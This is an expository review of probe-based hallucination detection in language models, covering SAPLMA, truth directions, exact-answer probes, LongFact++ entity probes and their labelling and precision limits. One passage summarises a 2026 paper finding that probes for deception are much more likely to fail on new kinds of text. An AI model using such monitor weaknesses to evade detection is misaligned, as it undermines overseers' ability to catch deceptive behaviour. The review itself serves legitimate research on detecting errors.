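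Random mistakes in labels do less harm than biased ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a share p of the labels is flipped at random, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the measured AUC as

measured AUC = true AUC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped at random, a true AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every detector's AUC moves towards 0.5, but their order stays the same. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order can change when the labels and the detector share a bias, such as a dependence on length. In its tests, ranking answers by length looked competitive under most word-overlap labels but came last when a language model judged correctness.

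*The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful than the other study did. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten answers had an AUC of 0.713 for Mistral, even with GPT-4o mini's labels, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. The two studies used different models and questions. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as errors, which could favour length if refusals were longer than ordinary short answers.

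Researchers can make a method look better by choosing labels that favour it. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 methods on several datasets, then picked the labelling rule that suited each method best. This raised the share of tests in which perplexity ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 44%. They recommend averaging the results from several language-model judges, since a single judge has biases and may give a different result when run again. With averaged judges, a version of semantic entropy that adjusts for answer length ranked in the top three in 56% of tests, more often than any other method.

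## Probes trained on constructed true and false statements (SAPLMA)

Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict how much a model's answers would vary. A more direct approach is to train a probe on statements that researchers already know to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They called their method SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"). The activations are the model's hidden states.

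Azaria and Mitchell expected hidden states to carry information about whether a statement is true, because this information helps a model predict what comes next. For example, a text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

A model can still write a false statement, because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural start to a sentence but hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", though Pluto is the second largest. A probe applied to the finished sentence might catch the error.

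### Statements from tables of facts

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they started from a table with one row per item.

1. Take an item and one of its properties, and write a true statement: "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1."
2. Pick another row at random and use its value instead: "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34." If the two rows have the same value, pick again.

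For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and then the opposite of each. Two people checked the statements, and the researchers removed 48 that at least one of them questioned.

All the false statements are therefore synthetic errors, about nine tenths of them made by swapping table rows. The model being probed read these statements but didn't write any of them. Random swaps also tend to be further from the truth than natural errors. One of Azaria and Mitchell's examples of a natural error puts the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine in Niger, another African country, while a random row could have put it anywhere in the world.

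### Training the classifier

The researchers fed each statement to two open models with 32 layers, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden state of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole statement. The researchers tried five layers, from the middle of the model to the end.

The probe is a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about a topic such as cities. The table shows accuracy on each left-out topic at the best layer for each model. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

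| Left-out topic | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

OPT-6.7B reached only 54% accuracy when shown a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true. A probe on BERT's hidden states also reached 54%, so the wording of the statements alone revealed little about whether they were true. The averages for SAPLMA are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer by its results on the test topics.

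### Sentences the model wrote

Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on natural errors. They gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three people checked these on the web and judged 48.6% of them true.

The probe trained on all six topics reached 63.6% accuracy on these sentences at its best layer. At layer 20, which had worked best on the constructed statements, it reached 60.3%. The threshold was part of the problem, since the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71.3%. The best threshold was 0.88 instead of 0.5, so a probe trained on constructed statements may need some labelled natural errors before it is usable. GPT-4 reached 84.4% when asked which sentences were true.

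Some of the sentences were also less clear-cut than the table-based ones. All three judges called "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. The test treated each sentence separately, whereas in a longer response the hidden state at the end of a sentence also reflects earlier sentences, some of which may be false.

SAPLMA remains in use. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and choosing the highest.

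### The negation objection

If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt SAPLMA and wrote negated versions of some of its statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy on scientific facts at three layers near the model's output.

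| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | 4th from last | 8th from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated | Other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated | All topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so 37% is worse than guessing. The probe was apparently responding to something that "not" doesn't reverse, such as how closely "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data helped only a little, even though the training data by then also included the original scientific facts with their labels.

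Later studies explain how a probe can get negated statements backwards. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes two directions in a model's hidden states that separate true statements from false ones. One works for all statements, while the other depends on *polarity*, meaning whether the statement is negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) defines them using four versions of each fact. Let t_A be the average hidden state of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. The general and polarity-dependent parts are

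t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2

t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

A probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn the direction t_A. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is then

t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the polarity-dependent part is larger, this is negative and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find t_G instead. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* is trained this way and distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

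The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the output, so this pattern can't fully explain their result.

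### Truth directions and their effect on the model

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied to the objection with simpler statements and a simpler probe. Their statements follow fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "[x] is larger than [y]", and many have negated or opposite versions. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe's direction θ runs from the average false statement to the average true one:

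θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

After subtracting the overall average from a new hidden state x, the probe calls the statement true if θ · x is positive.

These directions carried over well between topics in the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as the account of polarity predicts.

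Accurate classification doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does by changing the model's hidden states while it ran.

1. Give the model two statements about Spanish words, each followed by the correct label, TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement without a label.
2. Add θ to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it is false, or subtract θ if it is true.
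3. Record D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next token.

The effect on false statements is

effect = (D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. If D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85.

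That was the effect in Llama 2 13B when the direction came from statements about cities and their negations. The reverse shift, from true to false, had an effect of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe can therefore be accurate even if the direction it uses has less effect on the model's output. The experiment tested how the model labels statements it is given, so it doesn't show that the same direction determines whether the model writes false statements.

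### Truth, plausibility and common belief

Language models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned it was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. A probe could therefore score well on either set by detecting only how probable each statement is.

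In the negated sets, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63 and −0.89). For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have been detecting more than probability.

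The experiments that changed hidden states are less conclusive on this point. In Llama 2 13B, the direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had large effects (0.70 and 0.54). Marks and Tegmark tested all the directions on statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". These are harder to rule out because researchers need training statements that they can label with confidence and that the model has probably encountered, and most such statements are widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from common belief either.

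Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, another method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, uses only pairs of statements, one the negation of the other. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the two, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the scores add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it satisfies both terms perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did this, and were 50% to 57% accurate.

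### The tokens that contain the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes on errors that models made when answering questions. Four models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, generated free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. The researchers labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, usually automatically.

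The researchers found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token comes well after "Hartford", the word that makes the answer right or wrong. They therefore probed the *exact answer tokens*, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. The table shows AUCs for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia (TriviaQA), common-sense reasoning (Winobias) and mathematics. The last row uses only the lowest score that the model gave any exact answer token when generating it, without a probe.

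| What the detector reads | Trivia | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Token scores at the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia, from 0.81 at the last token to 0.83 at the exact answer. SAPLMA read the end of each statement, which is also where the false value appeared in most of its table-based statements. In free-form answers, the false value is seldom at the end.

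Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but none could fall below it because the researchers also counted a consistently reversed ranking as success. In a stricter comparison, the transferred probes rarely beat the token scores in the last row of the table, which need no training. The main exceptions were transfers between datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth rather than one universal signal.

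### Truth or recall

Even within trivia, some errors were harder to recognise from hidden states than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to predict the pattern of those answers. Across the four models, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that got many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising questions that a model consistently got wrong.

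A possible reason is that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to say truthfully that Obama studied in Chicago or falsely that he was born there. For an obscure person, a model has no such association and may guess a city.

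To separate these kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. The table shows AUCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

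| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, which required associated errors to depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. An score of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates true associations from false ones. Cheang and colleagues have better support for their argument that the signal is too weak to rely on.

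Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, making up about 29% of the errors for the most popular subjects and 1% for the least popular. SAPLMA's training data probably contain few associated errors, since a model is unlikely to have learned any link between hydrogen and the number 34.

### Better labels and text from other sources

A probe trained on ordinary labels may also rely on superficial clues, such as an answer's length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removes such clues by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word is correct. Right and wrong answers are followed by each word equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the word alone predicts the label.

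They trained probes for three small models on TriviaQA only, then tested them on two other sets of factual questions. The AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Probes trained with ordinary labels scored 0.61 to 0.69 on HaluEval and 0.54 to 0.64 on PopQA. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Since all three datasets test factual recall, a probe that detected only recall might transfer just as well as one that detected truth.

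Another question is whether a probe's training text must come from the model it will monitor. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Paper Notes' summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes a comparison of training text from other sources with the monitored model's ordinary output, its output when prompted to show a behaviour, and its output when given an incentive to show it. Probes for behaviours evident in the text generalised well, but probes for behaviours that depend on intent, such as deception, were much more likely to fail on new kinds of text.

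Factual errors don't fit neatly into either group. A wrong date appears in the text, but only a reader who knows the right one can recognise it. SAPLMA was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7B wrote, but this doesn't show which group factual errors fit better, because those sentences also differed from the training statements in form and subject.

### Locating the tokens that matter

Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the exact answer in each response, which works when a question has one short answer. A longer response can have factual errors in many places. Some later probes score every token in long answers and can also be used on text written by other models.

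*LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, first selects the tokens to examine. It scores each token's "factual criticality" with feature attribution, a family of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a result. In the Curie sentence, a good selection would include "Warsaw" and "1869" but leave out "in" and "with". A second stage analyses the hidden states of the selected tokens in sequence. The method outperformed earlier detectors that read hidden states on eight benchmarks.

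*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives independent evidence that a model's internal signals differ between factual tokens and other tokens. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, an attribution signal was high for answers, entities and numbers and near zero for function words such as "the". Abnormal spikes in the signal were also more frequent on hallucinated tokens than on others, so the signal may help identify errors as well as where to look for them.

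## Probes trained on search-checked names, dates and citations (LongFact++)

The probes described so far were trained on single statements or short answers to questions. A long answer about Marie Curie may contain dozens of names, dates and places, some right and some wrong. To train a probe on such text, researchers need to label each detail as right or wrong and mark its exact position. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to do both in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

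SAFE also searches the web, but it rewrites each claim before checking it, so its verdicts can't be matched to particular words in the original text. Obeso and colleagues checked entities instead, because an entity has a clear start and end and a detector can classify it as soon as the model has written it. They took the idea from HalluEntity, a set of GPT-3.5 biographies in which Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues had marked the false entities. HalluEntity's 157 biographies were too few to train the new probes, which needed thousands of examples.

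### Prompts that ask for detail

The team started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information that DeepMind had introduced along with SAFE. Models often gave vague answers to these, so the team created LongFact++, which has about ten times as many prompts, of four kinds:

- about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA
- about 1,000 questions on research topics that ask for references
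- 500 requests for biographies
- 500 questions about landmark American court cases

Models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases, which left nothing to label. The team also added a sentence to every prompt asking for as many specific details as possible. These prompts therefore elicited the errors in the answers by pushing the models to supply names and numbers they might not have learned.

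### How Claude labelled the answers

LongFact++ itself contains only prompts. The labelled data come from running them through a model and checking what it writes.

1. The model writes a long answer.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with web search, lists the entities in the answer, quoting as few words as possible for each.
3. Claude searches for evidence and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in its context as well as real. The year 1869 existed, but Curie wasn't born in it.
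4. A program looks for each quoted entity in the answer and discards any that it can't find. Claude sometimes invents these too, and might flag the size of an investment that the answer never mentioned.
5. The program labels every token in a "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information" entity as false, and all other tokens as correct.

In the Curie sentence, "Warsaw" would count as correct and "1869" as false. The remark about reading poetry at breakfast contains no entity, so its tokens would probably count as correct by default.

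Step 5 treats missing evidence as proof of error. This is questionable because evidence contradicted only about 6% of the claims that VeriScore would label "unsupported". Claude is also instructed to be sceptical of obscure claims and not to guess. A true detail that few web pages mention may therefore be labelled a hallucination in the training data.

### The probe and the problem of "born in 2002"

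The probe uses the same formula as LettuceDetect's output layer, with learned weights w and b. It applies the formula to each token's hidden state hᵢ at a layer near the end of the model:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

LettuceDetect compares the answer with a source document, but this probe uses only the hidden states the model already computes. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can score each token as the model generates it.

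The difficult part of training the probe is that the labels cover whole entities. If Claude marks "born in 2002" as false because the person was born in 2001, every token in the span is labeled false, even though "born" and "in" are correct and appear in many true statements. A probe trained to give those tokens high scores will wrongly learn to treat common words as signs of error.

Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two kinds of term in the loss:

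loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ vᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over tokens i in s)

Here yᵢ is the label of token i and yₛ is the label of entity span s, with 1 for false and 0 for correct. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is TokenHD's loss without its weights:

BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum on the left has a separate term for every token, while the sum on the right uses only the highest score in each span. Suppose the date is wrong and the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token terms add up to 6.32, nearly all of it from the three tokens with low scores. The span term is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to make it small. If the date were correct, the span term would be small only if every token had a low score. With these scores it would be 2.30, and the probe could reduce it only by lowering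 the score of "02".

ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The token terms give the probe many examples to learn from at the start, and the span terms later let it focus on the most informative token. The weight vᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for all others. Like TokenHD's weights, it keeps the many ordinary words from dominating the loss. It also reduces the effect of errors that Claude misses, because the probe adds little to the loss when it flags them.

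### Adapters that change the model

A linear probe can use only information that is already easy to read from a model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version that changes those states with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). A layer of a language model multiplies hidden states by large tables of weights. An adapter leaves a table W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 for that table holds about 131,000. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together.

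This also changes what the model writes. When the team trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B with nothing to hold them back, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Its answers beat the original model's in only 35.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. The remedy was to penalise differences between the two models' predictions:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × average of Σ q(t) log(q(t) / p(t))

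For each possible next token t, p(t) is the original model's probability and q(t) is the altered model's. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models' probabilities are the same. With λ at 0.5, the altered model scored 71.2% on MMLU and won 52.8% of comparisons, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

Most of the results below come from adapters trained with a much weaker penalty. With that penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model won only 34.4% of comparisons. The stronger penalty is better for keeping the adapters on while the model writes, and it reduces accuracy very little.

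### Results on four kinds of text

The main probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five open models. The table shows results for the largest of these, Llama 3.3 70B. The first three score columns are AUCs, and the last is the recall of the probe with adapters when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Recall at 10% false positives |
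|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probe did as well on medical prompts from HealthBench as on LongFact, which is encouraging because its training data included no HealthBench prompts. The mathematics result is more surprising, because the probe was trained on invented details such as names and dates, and the solutions contain few of these. The team therefore scored each solution by the highest probe score on any of its tokens and checked whether the final answer was right. These scores still often distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

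The probes' lead over semantic entropy on long answers is probably exaggerated. To measure semantic entropy for an entity, the team cut the answer off just before the entity and sampled ten continuations. After "Marie Curie was born in", a model might continue with "Warsaw" or "1867". Both are true but mean different things, so they raise the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their work on biographies by asking specific questions about each claim, but the comparison didn't include that version.

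The trivia test was also easier than ordinary trivia, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Even so, for Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics. The version of the probe with adapters beat both entropy measures.

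A more general limitation is that the long-answer tests score only the entities that Claude marked. The detector doesn't have to find these entities itself, and flagging ordinary words elsewhere doesn't lower its score. A program that highlights errors for an editor has to find the entities and avoid flagging ordinary words.

Asking a model directly whether it had hallucinated was a poor substitute for reading its hidden states. When the team asked models whether selected sentences from their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers. Training the models for this task improved their judgements only slightly.

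### Transfer between lengths and between models

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but with Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers didn't work well on long ones. Their AUC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long ones trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05. SAPLMA and most of the probes that followed it learned from short text, so their results may be weak evidence of how well they work on long answers.

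The probes transferred better between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models on that model's own answers, then ran each model and its probe on the other models' answers. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. A small model may not have learned enough facts for its probe to tell that an obscure detail written by a larger model is true.

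The training data transferred between models just as well. A probe for Mistral Small 24B trained on labelled answers by Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers. One set of expensive search-verified labels can therefore serve several models. The result also suggests that these probes don't rely mainly on internal signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, since a different model reading the text has no access to them.

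Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality common to all the models. That may be right, but Claude labelled the answers from all five models, so a probe that had learned what sort of detail Claude tends to reject would transfer equally well. The probes must at least have learned more than which types of entity are risky, because their AUC was similar within each of the common types, such as dates, people and organisations.

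### Stopping before a wrong answer

A detector that runs while a model is writing can stop it before it finishes a false statement. The team tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission of ignorance.

For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, correct answers therefore fell from about 212 to 96, and wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95.

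| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe prevented about 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. That trade-off could be acceptable where a wrong answer is very harmful, but it wouldn't be for most users. Obeso and colleagues call the approach impractical in its current form.

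### How good are the labels?

All the results for long answers measure agreement with Claude's labels, so they depend on how accurate those labels are. One person checked 50 of the entities Claude had marked by searching the web, without seeing Claude's verdicts, and agreed with 84% of the verdicts. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also couldn't reveal errors that Claude had overlooked, because it covered only entities Claude had marked.

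To measure how many errors Claude catches, the team used synthetic ones. A language model reworded Wikipedia passages as conversation and inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, and the team recorded each change. Claude caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Whenever it marked a span that overlapped an inserted error, it gave the right verdict. It missed the other 175 errors because it never marked them.

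Much of the evidence for these search-verified labels comes from inserted errors. Obeso and colleagues suspect that natural errors are harder to find, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than what a model writes about an obscure topic.

Because most entities are true, a false-positive rate of 15.8% can make many of the "false" labels wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 entities are false. At the audit's rates, Claude would label 161 of the 200 false entities and 126 of the 800 true ones as false. Only 161 of those 287 "false" labels, or 56%, would be right, even though 835 of all 1,000 labels would be. The 84% agreement with a person therefore doesn't show that the "false" labels are reliable.

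The audit may overcount Claude's false positives. Its passages had about nine inserted errors each, and one error can make a neighbouring detail wrong. For example, replacing "Curie" with "Einstein" in "Curie was born in 1867" makes the unchanged year false too. Claude would be right to reject the year, but the audit would count a false positive.

The probes' high scores are also odd. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.90, but a perfect detector, which ranks every false entity above every true one, would score only about 0.78 against the labels in the example above. Of the entities labelled false, it would rank the 56% that are labelled correctly above everything else. The other 44% are really true, so it could rank them above other true entities only by chance, which gives 0.56 + 0.44/2.

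Several explanations are possible. Errors may have been much more common than one in five, which would raise the ceiling (to 0.90 if the rate were 44%). Claude may also have judged the models' answers more accurately than the reworded passages. More worryingly, Claude's mistakes may follow a pattern. If it tends to reject true but obscure details because its searches turn up little, a probe could learn to recognise obscure details and be scored as correct for repeating Claude's mistakes.

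Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than the one that first labelled them, raised the probes' AUC by about 0.01. The labels therefore don't depend much on which of the two models writes them. But both models come from the same company and use the same kind of search, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### How often a flag is right

Even with perfect labels, the usefulness of a flag depends on how common errors are. If a share π of entities is false, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate α, then

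precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)α)

The table applies this to the best LongFact result, a recall of 72% with 10% false positives, for 1,000 entities.

| False entities | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one in five) | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| 50 (one in twenty) | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The detector has the same AUC and recall in every row, but its precision depends on how common false entities are. Most of its flags are correct when one entity in five is false, but nearly three in four are false alarms when only one in twenty is. To reach 90% precision at the one-in-twenty rate without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

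This is a serious problem for all kinds of detectors, because better models make fewer errors, so a detector can become less useful even if it separates errors from correct text as well as before. Tests on prompts designed to provoke errors also overstate how well a detector would work in ordinary use, where a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

### Wrong relations between real things

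Entity labels suit errors that consist of one invented detail, such as a court case that never happened or an article that nobody wrote. Many other errors come from connecting real details wrongly. When a model writes that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 with her husband, the prize, the year and the husband are all real, and no single entity is necessarily wrong.

Claude's instructions partly cover this problem by requiring each entity to be correct in its context. Claude might therefore reject "1903", "Nobel Prize in Chemistry", or both. When no single entity seemed wrong, it sometimes marked a whole clause. One such clause said that the US Senate never ratified something because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. Jackson was a real senator, but the clause might still be wrong about what he did.

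These long spans are a minority. In answers by Llama 3.1 8B, half of the marked spans had five tokens or fewer, and 90% had no more than 13. Marking long spans catches some errors that a strict rule about entities would miss, but it gives up some of the clear boundaries that made entities attractive. The maximum in the loss is also taken over more tokens in a long span, so the highest score may not fall on the words that need correcting.

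Errors that connect real things are often the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to recognise from hidden states. They may therefore be harder for a probe to recognise, even when labelled, and they may also be labelled less often.

The method doesn't cover contradictions of a source document or errors that involve no entity. Obeso and colleagues didn't target reasoning mistakes either, but the mathematics test suggests that their probes catch some of them.

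### Are more complicated probes better?

A linear probe computes one weighted sum. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of features. They trained both kinds of probe on LongFact++ labels, using the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B. They also changed the loss by replacing the maximum score over a span with a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens, and by adding a term that penalised high scores on too many tokens.

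Liang and Wang report that their small network had a clearly higher AUC than their linear probe on LongFact (0.953 against 0.902), but recall at 10% false positives rose only from 69% to 70%. On the medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUC. The small network did far better only on trivia, where recall rose from 17% to 69%. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 76% on trivia, so the weak result for Liang and Wang's linear probe may have more to do with how they trained or tested it than with its being linear.

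Liang and Wang also report AUC and accuracy figures that are identical to four decimal places in every row of their results. The two measure different things and should almost never match, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. Until someone repeats the comparison, it offers little support for replacing the linear probe.

Their search for the best layer is more useful. They chose layer 22 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, while Obeso and colleagues' rule of reading the state 95% of the way through the model gives layer 30, so a fixed position may not suit every model.

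### First tokens and outside readers

The loss over a span lets the probe learn which token signals an error. Snel and Oh looked for that token directly by measuring uncertainty, and found that it was usually the first in the span. This held for later errors in a response as well as the first one, but the strength of the pattern varied greatly between responses. They suggested that hidden states might show the effect more clearly.

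Gupta and Buscaldi used hidden states to find where errors begin. On answers by SmolLM2, they added a layer that rules out impossible label sequences, such as an error that continues without having begun. This raised the precision for an error's first token from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered the recall from 0.40 to 0.24. Hidden states from a random set of layers worked about as well as those from the layers they had carefully chosen, or better.

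Their work also bears on whether a model's errors are best detected using that same model. They had SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers written by the larger Mistral 7B. Using the best classifier for each model, the area under the precision-recall curve for first tokens was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral reading its own answers. Guessing would score 0.005.

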